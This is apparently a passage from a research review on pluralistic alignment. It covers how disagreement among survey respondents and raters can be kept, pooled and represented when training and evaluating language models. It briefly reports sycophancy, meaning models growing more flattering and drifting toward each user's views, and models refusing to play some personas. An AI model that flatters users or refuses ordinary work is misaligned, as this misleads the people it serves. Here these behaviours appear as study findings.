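$$\mu \ln \sigma(d) + (1-\mu)\ln\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big),$$

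where $\sigma(d)$ is the probability that the model prefers the first reply. This is the log score for two options, so the best the model can do is to set that probability to $\mu$. But $\mu$ isn't simply the share of people who preferred the reply, since the method weights annotators partly by how close they are to the group's consensus. Their test of contested cases also treats 50% as the ideal prediction, whatever the real split. A model that reported 70% for a 70/30 comparison would lose points for being right.

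### Combining perspectives when the model answers

All of these methods need data on how people actually disagree, which may not exist for a new question or an unsurveyed country. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do without such data. For each question, a language model chooses relevant attributes, such as age, sex and religion, and the system combines them into demographic groups using public population statistics. A language model then writes a typical persona for each group and several perspectives that people in it might hold. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective, and the system averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

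To test the effect of using several perspectives per group, Wu and colleagues kept the same groups but allowed only one perspective in each. They compared both versions' predictions with real answers from people who matched each group's attributes, where survey data existed. Using several perspectives reduced the distance from the real distributions by 30% for the groups and 33% for whole countries. A model that assumes one outlook per demographic group therefore predicts that group's answers less accurately, even without being trained on consensus.

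Averaging many predictions makes the result less extreme, and that alone could bring an overconfident model closer to the truth. But some evidence suggests that averaging doesn't fully explain the improvement. On questions where over 60% of a country gave the same answer, the predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of the other methods. Removing the demographic groups while still asking for varied viewpoints also made the predictions match people's answers less closely in most of the tests.

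Wu and colleagues compared their system with the fine-tuning method of Cao and colleagues on questions that neither had used for training. The figures are Jensen–Shannon distances, for which lower is better:

| Model | Prompt naming the country | Fine-tuned on answer shares | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
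| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism did best on three of the four models without using any survey answers, but the comparison is probably unfair to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-7B's predictions much worse than a plain prompt did, whereas it improved all seven models in the original study, so something likely went wrong in the Qwen run. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B gave the best result in the table, so real answers seem worth using where a developer has them and can get the training to work.

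The system did best when it gave every group equal weight regardless of size. This is a warning sign, because accurate group predictions should give the best national estimate when weighted by population. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions were less accurate for larger groups, which helps explain the result, but they couldn't say why. They also warn that the personas may reproduce stereotypes and that removing implausible groups may delete real minorities.

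### What keeping disagreement did to chatbots

The toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct comparison between keeping disagreement and filtering it out. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, but by 0.039 when they kept only the replies on which all raters agreed. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained chatbots' writing from 0 to 1. The figures are pooled across seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without the usual safety training.

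The weak result for consensus is hard to interpret because requiring full agreement probably left only around 260 replies. The supplement states that this method "results in fewer examples" but gives no count. The loss may have been even greater because DPO needs a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. If the researchers formed these pairs after filtering, and each reply had a 15% chance of being kept, only about 2% of the possible pairs would remain. A model trained on so little data will hardly change, whatever the quality of the labels. The remaining replies also probably had fewer raters than average, since two people are more likely to agree than four.

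This objection applies less to the advantage of averaging over majority vote, because both methods leave similar amounts of data. Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, with 1,761 labels instead of 5,475, so tripling the number of labels made little difference at that scale.

Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. Ali and colleagues found a reduction of 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 when they collapsed the ratings to three levels, and 0.198 with two. How they handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings the model learned from. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than using the majority vote, while models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's by 0.035.

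Sorting raters by demographics would not have produced consensus, because agreement within groups was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44. Each group was defined by only one trait, so narrower groups might agree more.

The biggest limitation is still that toxicity does not measure how faithfully a model represents the raters' opinions. A chatbot could become less toxic by giving blander replies. And if some group found the original replies acceptable, a model that represented that group faithfully might score as more toxic.

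### Why DVMap's ablation points the other way

In DVMap's ablation, removing divided cells raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Even if that gain is not due to chance, it can be consistent with the experiment by Ali and colleagues, because the two studies used the disputed data for different purposes.

The 0/1 reward is the most important difference. When Zhu and colleagues added the divided cells, they labelled each with its majority answer, which erased the split and left a less reliable label. Filtering out cells labelled this way may well help. But both versions in the ablation ignore disagreement, and Zhu and colleagues did not test one that could learn from it.

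The tests also favoured opposite treatments. DVMap's test cells from the training countries had passed the same filter, so a model was not penalised there for knowing little about divided groups. The toxicity experiment measured chatbots' responses to prompts and did not require raters to agree.

DVMap's filter also removed much less data, about 9% of the samples, whereas requiring full agreement on toxicity removed about 85% of the replies. Discarding disputed labels can do little harm when there are few of them, but a lot when they make up most of the data. The earlier annotation experiments fit this explanation, since a moderate filter helped and a strict one hurt.

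The learning algorithm could also matter. The comparison of rating treatments used DPO, whereas DVMap uses GRPO, and an advantage for one kind of data under DPO might not carry over to GRPO. When Ali and colleagues trained models to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle whether the filter helps. It would train four versions of one model on survey answers, one for each combination of filtered or unfiltered data with a 0/1 reward or a log score. All four training sets should be the same size, and the test should include divided cells. The algebra suggests that the filter will help a little or make no difference under the 0/1 reward, and that it will hurt under the log score, because training only on unanimous cells gives a model no incentive to predict a split. If the filter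 improved predictions for divided groups even under the log score, that would be a much better argument for it than the present ablation.

### What a distributional target costs

A distribution of survey answers includes people's mistakes. If everyone in a group holds the same view but mistakenly gives the other answer 11.6% of the time, a model trained with the log score will learn to report an 88/12 split. That split correctly forecasts the next poll, but it makes the error rate look like a dissenting minority. Consensus filtering sometimes removes such errors, and a developer who stops using it needs retest data to distinguish errors from real dissent. Shares based on a handful of respondents are also unreliable, so estimates for small cells need to draw on data from similar groups.

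The log score also heavily penalizes a model for giving a very low probability to an answer that appears in the data. Suppose an interviewer records the wrong option, and the model had given that option a probability of one in a million. That single record adds 13.8 points to the penalty, as much as 27 ordinary records of an answer to which the model gave 60%. Training can then change the model considerably to fit a clerical error. Squared error limits the penalty, but it is less sensitive to whether a small minority is 1% of the group or nearly absent.

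Cao and colleagues caution that their models, which are fine-tuned on the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, can only predict distributions of survey answers, and that they have no evidence of benefits in general use. The models also answer immediately, so a developer who switches to this method loses the written reasoning that DVMap's model gives for each prediction. It should be possible to predict the full distribution and keep the reasoning. DVMap's model could reason as before and then state a percentage for every option, and the reward could be the log score of those percentages against the cell's recorded shares. The model would then have to explain why people with the same profile disagree, rather than why they supposedly all give the same answer.

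## Estimate small groups and individuals without discarding answers

A distribution estimated from two people's answers is no more reliable than a consensus between them. If a survey interviews only two women in a demographic group and both agree that men make better political leaders, the raw shares are 100% and 0%. If only one agrees, the shares are 50% and 50%. Neither result reliably predicts how other women in the group would answer. Survey statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades through partial pooling, which combines each small group's answers with answers from similar groups. This method doesn't require the members of a group to agree.

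### Combine a cell's answers with those of similar cells

Suppose $n$ people in a cell answer a yes-or-no question, and a share $\mu$ of the people in similar cells say yes. Partial pooling estimates the cell's share as

$$\frac{\text{yes answers} + k\mu}{n + k}.$$

The number $k$ sets how much weight the similar cells get. Setting $\mu = 0.5$ and $k = 10$ is the same as adding ten imaginary respondents, five who say yes and five who say no. If four real respondents all say yes, the estimate is then $(4+5)/14 = 0.64$, not 1. If a fifth says no, the estimate falls to $9/15 = 0.60$, whereas DVMap's rule would remove the whole cell.

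The right value of $k$ depends on how much the groups really differ. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, give a formula for the weight that a group's own answers receive. In the simplest case it is

$$c = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}\right)^{-1} = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single answers within a group, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the groups' true averages around their common mean, and $\lambda$ is a pooling strength that ordinary multilevel models set to 1. If the true shares typically lie about 15 percentage points from an average of 50%, $k$ is about 10. The table shows the estimate for a unanimous cell under three assumptions about this typical distance.

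| Respondents, all saying yes | 30 points ($k \approx 1.8$) | 15 points ($k \approx 10$) | 5 points ($k \approx 99$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 51% |
| 4 | 85% | 64% | 52% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 55% |
| 30 | 97% | 88% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 75% |

As the cell gains respondents, its own answers count for more and those from similar cells count for less. The weights also depend on $\mu$. Suppose nine in ten people in similar cells say that family is very important. If the cell has two respondents and both agree, the estimate is 92%. If it has only one respondent, who disagrees, the estimate is 82%.

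For a question with several options, a developer can apply the same formula to each option separately. The estimated shares add up to 100%, so they can be used directly as a target for the log score. An option that nobody in the cell chose still gets a small share if people in similar cells chose it, so training doesn't push the model towards ruling it out.

A language model trained on everyone's answers already does something like this pooling, because the same weights produce its predictions for every profile. But nobody chooses or reports how strongly it pools, and a developer can't easily tell whether a prediction for a rare profile comes from that group's answers or from everyone else's.

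### Model each attribute, then weight by population

Using the national average for $\mu$ would bring back much of the problem with national labels. It is better to predict $\mu$ from the cell's attributes. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, did this for American pre-election polls, and the method is now called multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. A basic model of this kind has the form

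$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + a_{\text{age}} + a_{\text{sex}} + a_{\text{religion}} + \dots$$

The number $b$ is a baseline, and each $a$ is the effect of one attribute. Suppose the baseline is 0, being over 65 adds 0.5, being Catholic adds 0.4 and being a woman subtracts 0.2. Then $z = 0.7$, and the estimate for Catholic women over 65 is 67%, even if the survey reached none of them.

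The model also pools the effects. If a survey reached only six Buddhists, the estimated effect of being Buddhist stays close to zero unless their answers are very distinctive. *Know your population and know your model* (2019), an introduction to the method, describes a continuum from no pooling, where each group's estimate uses only its own answers, to full pooling, where every group gets the same estimate. The data determine where the model falls on that continuum.

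DVMap's 11 attributes define far more cells than any country has respondents. Surveys often have this problem, and *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) recommends multilevel models for it because they give stable estimates even in cells with zero or one respondent. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) observes that applications usually treat group effects as independent, and argues for models that include more of what statisticians know about the categories. For example, a model can assume that neighbouring age bands resemble each other.

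Poststratification, the second step, combines the cell estimates into an estimate for a broader group. Each cell counts in proportion to its share of the population:

$$\theta = \sum_c \pi_c\, y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is the estimate for cell $c$ and $\pi_c$ is its population share. Suppose a region has three kinds of people, with estimates of 64%, 50% and 30%, who make up 20%, 50% and 30% of its population. The regional estimate is 47%. If half of the survey's respondents happened to be of the first kind, 30% of the second and 20% of the third, weighting by respondents would have given 53%.

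Elections are a good test of the method because the true result becomes known. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applied it to national polls from 1988 and 1992, with 64 demographic categories in each of the 50 states. The method predicted state results better than the models political scientists more commonly used. *Deep Interactions with MRP* (Ghitza and Gelman, 2013) estimated turnout and voting in 2004 and 2008 for subgroups defined by combinations of demographic and geographic traits.

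Estimates for groups that small are harder to check, because nobody publishes election results by income and ethnicity. A preregistered replication by Lei and colleagues (2017) found the same general pattern of income and voting in 2008 but differences in particular states. FORRT's *Deep Interactions with MRP*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. A developer should probably trust the broad patterns in such estimates more than the estimate for any one group.

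### When the census lacks the table

A developer who trains a model to answer for single profiles needs only the regression. If the target is a country, a region or a broad group such as Catholics, the developer also needs population weights, which may not exist. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, explains that privacy rules usually limit census tables for small areas to a few variables at a time. A census might report age by sex and sex by education, but not all three together. For DVMap's profile, the developer would need a table that crosses religion, language, income and eight other attributes.

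Researchers often fill the gap by assuming that the attributes are independent, or by borrowing their correlations from a national survey. Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the published tables allow. Suppose half of a region's people are women and half are religious, and that the regression gives these estimates:

| | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 40% |
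| Men | 60% | 10% |

If $r$ is the unknown share of the population who are religious women, the regional estimate is $0.5 - 0.2r$. Since $r$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the estimate lies between 40% and 50%. Assuming that sex and religion are independent sets $r$ at 0.25 and gives a single estimate of 45%, which hides this range. If the figure for non-religious men were 30%, the effects of sex and religion would add up, and the estimate would be 50% for any value of $r$. Models with more complicated effects therefore depend more on tables that the census may not publish.

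When Marbach applied the method to Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish places with high support from those with low support. Using the extra tables this way was also often more accurate than limiting the model to variables that the census cross-tabulates. The ranges will be wider for countries with poor census data, including several that alignment researchers most want to represent.

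### Whether pooling erases a distinctive group

Pooling can obscure minority views because it pulls estimates for small groups towards the average of similar groups, and some small groups do differ from that average.

Suppose 90% of a small religious community say yes, compared with 50% of people in similar groups. If the survey reaches four members and $k$ is 10, the pooled estimate averages $(3.6+5)/14 = 61\%$. Its typical error, counting both this bias and chance, is 29 percentage points, compared with 15 for the raw share from the same four people. For a group whose true share is 55%, the pooled estimate is typically off by 8 points and the raw share by 25. With four respondents, pooling is more accurate whenever the true share lies between about 22% and 78%. It is less accurate outside that range, where distinctive groups are likely to fall.

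Clinical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how well a drug works in small subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) used simulations to compare several ways of pooling. All of them had lower overall error than estimating each subgroup separately, and the choice among them mattered much less than whether to pool at all. But for some subgroups, the 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Models that pooled across all patient characteristics at once had the most bias and overly narrow intervals in subgroups where the drug's effect was unusual.

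One way to reduce the damage is to add an interaction term, which lets a combination of attributes have its own effect. Suppose there are twelve cells with four respondents each, and 90% of people in every cell would answer yes because they share one combination of age and religion. A term for that combination uses all 48 respondents, and with the same $k$ its estimate averages 83% instead of 61%. However, the researcher has to choose which interactions to include. *Reevaluating machine learning for MRP* warns that estimates may get worse when a model omits important ones, and *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* cautions that adding every possible one can make estimates unstable.

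Developers can also report how uncertain each estimate is. For the cell with four unanimous respondents, the estimate of 64% has a 95% range of 39% to 86%. Four answers can't rule out either a majority against or an overwhelming majority in favour, and the range reflects this. But the range assumes that the cell resembles the cells it was pooled with, so it misses the group's real share of 90% in the case above. Fairall and Glinnan recommend showing how the results change with the strength of pooling. For this cell, the estimate rises from 52% to 85% when $k$ falls from 99 to 1.8, which shows readers that it depends mostly on the pooling assumption.

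Only more data can fully fix this problem. If the survey interviewed 100 members of the religious community instead of four, the pooled estimate would average 86%. Oversampling, or interviewing more members of a small group than its population share requires, makes this affordable, and poststratification then restores the group's proper weight in the national figure. Oversampling can't help with surveys that are already finished, such as wave 7 of the World Values Survey.

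Consensus filtering has a 34% chance of discarding all four answers from this community, although it doesn't pull small cells towards an average as pooling does. Pooling records that the group leans towards yes, and its estimate becomes more accurate as more people answer.

### Model people instead of cells

Pooling improves the estimate for a cell, but it still gives everyone in the cell the same prediction. Another approach is to predict each person's answers and then calculate group figures from them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed an influential version for moderating online comments in *Jury Learning*. They objected that a classifier trained on majority votes reflects the views of whichever group is largest among the annotators. A classifier that outputs "60% would call this toxic" is little better for a moderator who needs to know who disagrees and why.

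In jury learning, a moderator specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men, with a certain number of Black members. The system selects real annotators who fit it, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result. The moderator therefore chooses explicitly whose opinions count, instead of leaving that to accident as majority voting does.

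The model learns a numerical representation of each comment, each annotator and each demographic group. The group representation uses the ratings of everyone in the group, and the annotator's own representation captures how that person differs from it. This resembles partial pooling, with individuals in place of cells. The training data came from 17,280 people, each of whom had rated at least 20 comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. On comments that nobody had rated in training, the average error was:

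| What the model knows about the annotator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Demographic groups | 0.81 |
| Demographic groups and the person's own ratings | 0.61 |

Group membership accounts for about a third of the total improvement, and the person's own ratings account for the rest. Jury learning reduced error most for the people whose ratings the ordinary classifier had predicted least accurately. Average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. When 16 community moderators designed their own juries, the choice of jurors changed 14% of the decisions.

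Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the same danger of erasure. A model that uses similar people's ratings can "borrow *too much*", particularly for small groups, and give moderators false confidence that they have heard an unusual perspective. Their interface prevents moderators from filling a jury from a group with too few annotators and prompts them to collect more data. This is better than deleting the group or treating it as unanimous.

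Models of individuals need data that link many judgements to each person, which most datasets of chatbot feedback lacked. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides such data from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants described their values and how they thought an AI should behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings, or about 45 per person. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values, and two on something controversial in their community.

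The British and US samples matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but the full dataset includes only English speakers from an online work platform and is disproportionately White, Western and educated. Participants also disagreed about how important it is for a chatbot to reflect their values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54 on a 100-point scale.

### What past answers add to demographics

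In earlier experiments with survey respondents, a person's other answers predicted a new answer much better than demographics did. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short written description can also predict a person's answers well. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model reads the profile and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved the log score of predictions for people outside the training data.

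Past ratings were generally the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics did little to help predict toxicity and hate-speech ratings, but they were more informative than value profiles on a survey of American political opinion, where the demographics included party and ideology. Demographics can therefore be useful for survey-based targets when they include the right attribute, but DVMap's 11 attributes do not include politics.

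Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by value profile instead of demographics. On the political survey, two such groups preserved 51% of the information in people's past ratings, and eight preserved about as much as a separate profile for each person. The groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the method used no data on anyone's ideology. On one set of toxicity ratings, two groups preserved 60% of the information, and when people were sorted into four groups, each demographic was spread almost evenly among them. Grouping preserved much less information on hate speech. So a few shared outlooks explain much of the disagreement on some subjects, and a developer can find them without assuming that they correspond to age or religion.

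A developer working with the World Values Survey could use this approach without collecting new data, because each respondent answered many more questions than the 16 in DVMap. For example, the survey also asks whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. If two women with identical profiles disagree about political leaders, their answers to that question may well explain the difference. The model would then have a basis for predicting their opposite answers, so the developer would not need to remove them as contradictory.

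Predicting people's opinions is easier than pleasing them in conversation. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later. Each talked to four versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which. One version had learned a short code for each participant from that person's PRISM ratings, and another had been trained on everyone's ratings together.

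| Version | Chosen for best first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Knowing the individual added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point rating scale to what the model gained from a diverse group of raters. Prompting did worse than no personalisation, largely because it produced shorter replies. Its average rating was 52 when the description contained only demographics and 59 when it summarised the person's past preferences.

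These results are consistent with the work on value profiles. Participants chose their own topics, and a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn what people who raise a certain topic tend to want. Many of the preferences were also about style, and people differ less on style than on politics. Fine-tuning made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rated both favorably. A model that people rate highly may have learned to please them without representing their values any better.

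### What individual models cost

Privacy is the most serious drawback of value profiles. A value profile is a guess about what someone believes, and people may not want a company to make or keep that guess. The guess may also be wrong, because several sets of values can explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own. The *PRISM-X* participants seem to agree. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods based on their explicit ratings and stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychology. A demographic profile requires less information about a person, but that doesn't make people comfortable with a model guessing their values from it.

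Models of individuals also need many answers per person. Gordon and colleagues had at least 20 from every annotator, and PRISM has about 45. A new user has none, so the personalised model in *PRISM-X* falls back on a code for a generic user. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found that demographics barely improved predictions for unfamiliar annotators, so asking a new user a few well-chosen questions would probably be more useful than relying on demographics.

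Finally, predicting individuals doesn't reveal how common a view is, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. In principle, a developer can average the predictions for everyone in a group:

$$P(y \mid x, g) = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} P(y \mid x, i),$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people in group $g$. The average has to use each person's predicted probabilities. Suppose the model gives every member of a group a 60% chance of saying yes. Averaging the probabilities gives 60%, but counting each person's most likely answer gives 100%, a unanimous group that doesn't exist.

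The people in the data also have to resemble the population. An average over PRISM participants describes English-speaking online workers, even if each prediction is accurate. To describe a country, the developer has to weight participants by their demographic group's share of its population, which requires the same census tables as MRP.

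## Decide what the model should say when a group is divided

Suppose a married Catholic woman asks an assistant what women like her think about homosexual couples as parents. The developer has kept the full distribution of answers and has good estimates that 70% of her group think such couples are as good at parenting as other couples, while 30% don't. The assistant could give only the majority's view, pick one of the two views at random with a 70% chance of choosing the majority's, state the split with reasons on each side, or ask what she thinks.

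The figures don't determine which of these is best. Wu and Bodhwani accept, for example, that a tool for public debate may deliberately give neglected arguments more room than their share.

### What each response is good for

| Response | Advice | Survey simulation | Role-play | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's view alone | Misleading about three in ten | Wrong, since nobody dissents | Makes every character typical | Reasonable if both errors cost about the same |
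| Random draw | Arbitrary | Right over many runs | Good, if the character keeps the view | Treats identical posts differently |
| Split with reasons | Best first answer | Good, if only the shares matter | Breaks character | Helps the moderator, but decides nothing |
| Question to the user | Good as a follow-up | No use | Good before the scene starts | Can clarify a report |

The woman asked about a group, so the assistant can answer her correctly only by stating how the group is split. If 1,000 women from her group asked and the assistant always gave the majority's view, 300 of them would hear only the view they reject. If it instead picked a view at random in proportion to the 70/30 split, 420 would, since $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Asking for her own view is useful if she really wants help with a decision, such as how to respond to her sister's plan to adopt with a female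 partner, but a reply that did only that would evade her question.

In a survey simulation, random draws reproduce a group's split over many runs, but asking the model for percentages takes fewer runs. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) prompts 30 copies of a model per group, each with a different persona. Each copy gives a percentage for every option, and the method averages them. If each copy gave a single answer drawn from a 70/30 split, the result would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/30}$, or 8.4 percentage points, and could easily come out at 60/40.

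Any random draw should use the recorded shares, because a model that invents members of a group makes them too much alike. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 Korean personas with national surveys. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol played two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region, they chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same way. On one question about work and family, every persona took a position that had 61% support in the survey. More random sampling didn't close the gap, though the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off.

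A character in a role-play needs one view and should keep it. The developer can pick the view at random when the scene begins, weighted so that about three in ten such characters disagree with the majority. If the user has already chosen the character's opinion, the model should use that instead.

Moderators have to make one decision for everybody. Suppose 30% of a comment's readers find it threatening and 70% see nothing wrong with it. Let $a$ be the harm to each threatened reader if the comment stays up, and $b$ the cost to each of the others if it comes down. Removing it does less harm when

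$$0.3a > 0.7b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{a}{b} > 2.33.$$

The majority's view is therefore the right basis only if the two possible mistakes are similarly bad. A moderator who has only the majority's label can't make this calculation. Someone still has to set $a$ and $b$, because a survey of opinions about the comment won't supply them.

### How OvertonBench measures coverage

A model that says a group is divided should cover the views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, OvertonBench, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. It has 60 questions, 15 on American politics and the rest on subjects such as family, religion and work. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote short answers to three questions, voted on at least ten answers by other people, and rated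 from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight language models represented their perspective.

The researchers sorted the participants on each question into clusters according to their votes and treated each cluster as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the people in that cluster give it an average rating of at least 4. Its coverage is

$$\frac{\text{viewpoints covered}}{\text{all viewpoints found}},$$

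and a model's score is its average coverage over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. For the Catholic woman's question, if people feel represented exactly when a response includes their view, the scores would be:

| Response | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's view alone | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Random draw | 0.5 | 0.58 on average |
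| Split with reasons | 1 | 1 |
| Question to the user | 0 | 0 |

The models scored far lower than a response that fully described the split would have. Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Even picking the best of the eight models' responses for each viewpoint would have given only 0.69. On the weighted measure, a response that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. On gun control, participants formed six clusters. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which held about two thirds of the participants, and the other seven models covered none.

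Low scores don't necessarily mean that the models left views out. A woman in the minority might give a 3 to a response that spends half its length on the other side. If the majority did the same, a fair account of the split would cover nobody.

The unweighted score also has the same weakness as DVMap's corpus, because some clusters contain one person. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the political questions produced 9.6 clusters on average. On conversion therapy, o4-mini covered five of 13 clusters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two, for unweighted scores of 0.385 and 0.154. Their weighted scores were much closer, at 0.869 and 0.820, so the three extra clusters seem to have had one member each. The clusters generally reflect real differences, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from others, but the weighted score is safer to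 rely on.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that raters in an earlier study tended to see models with broader coverage as more politically slanted ($r = -0.41$ between coverage and neutrality). This is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while representing hardly anyone, but the correlation is based on only seven models.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the human ratings for three newer models. On the political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, compared with 0.362 for the older o4-mini. Such predictions had been off by 0.10 for one earlier model, so only Gemini 3 Pro's score is clearly lower than the others. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

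Developers can train a model to cover several views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used GRPO, the algorithm behind DVMap, but rewarded a whole list of views. The reward rises with the share of reference views that the list covers and the share of its entries that are distinct, so a model can't maximise it by giving only the most popular answer. A 3-billion-parameter model's average coverage score was 27.2 when it was only instructed to cover several views, and 46.7 after training.

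Language models generated the reference views, people reviewed them, and the researchers then had a model add more until every situation had at least five. The drawback is that a model trained this way may learn to produce five views on a question where people hold two. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the listed views that people support. If an assistant gave the Catholic woman both real views and three that nobody in her group holds, it would have 100% coverage but 40% validity. Wu and Bodhwani also found no eligible study that measured coverage within a country or a demographic subgroup, so a developer can't look up how well any model would answer her.

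### Characters whose views are unusual for their group

In role-play, a model may also slip back to a group's typical view even when the user has asked for a less common one. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, to write statements as a person with a given identity and opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged which side each statement supported. The models took the requested side 9.7 percentage points less often when the opinion was unusual for the identity. The gap was largest for political identities, where the models took the requested side 92.5% of the time for typical opinions and 75.9% for unusual ones.

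Many people hold some views that are unusual for their group. Liu and colleagues calculated from a Pew survey that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. They also found that, of the models they tested, GPT-3.5 followed instructions best overall, but its statements for any one persona were by far the most alike.

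Those models are long out of date, so the 9.7-point gap is weak evidence about current ones. Newer research suggests that the general problem persists, at least in small models. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters could pick the answers that real survey respondents gave. Many of these respondents held views that were rare for people with their background. Given only a persona description, the models picked the person's answer 27% to 29% of the time. Further training, with simulated interview turns to keep the persona stable, raised this to between 38% and 41%.

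Some of that gain may be unrelated to unusual views. Before training, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on the political questions, which suggests each gave nearly everyone the same option. Several of the later results are consistent with individual runs scoring either 13.8% or 47.2%, which would happen if training had merely switched the model to a more popular option. On religion, the Llama model did slightly worse after the full procedure.

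Other failures can occur before the character expresses an opinion. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that models refused to play some personas because the personas' traits seemed contradictory. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews evidence that a model prompted with an identity often reflects what outsiders think of a group rather than what its members say about themselves. A developer should therefore put a character's dissenting view, and a reason for it, in the prompt. A devout Catholic who supports her sister's adoption because she has watched the couple raise a foster child is harder to reduce to a stereotype than one who merely agrees with it.

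### The case for keeping disagreement visible

An assistant could report the 70/30 split accurately and then abandon it in its next message. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that pluralism usually fails in this way. Developers train assistants on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the assistant drifts towards what each user already believes. Its answers may look diverse across all users, even though each user sees only their own view.

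They ask three things of an assistant. It should mark a contested view as one among several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence, and change its position only for a reason. Their Pluralistic Repair Score averages the product of these over the replies $T$ in which a user has pressed the assistant without offering anything new:

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} S_t\, G_t\, R_t.$$

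$S_t$ is 1 if the reply marks the view as partial, and $G_t$ is 1 if it names the conflict. Otherwise each is 0. $R_t$ is 1 if the assistant holds its position with a justification or changes it for a good reason, 0 if it gives in, and in between for mixed cases. The three scores are multiplied, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

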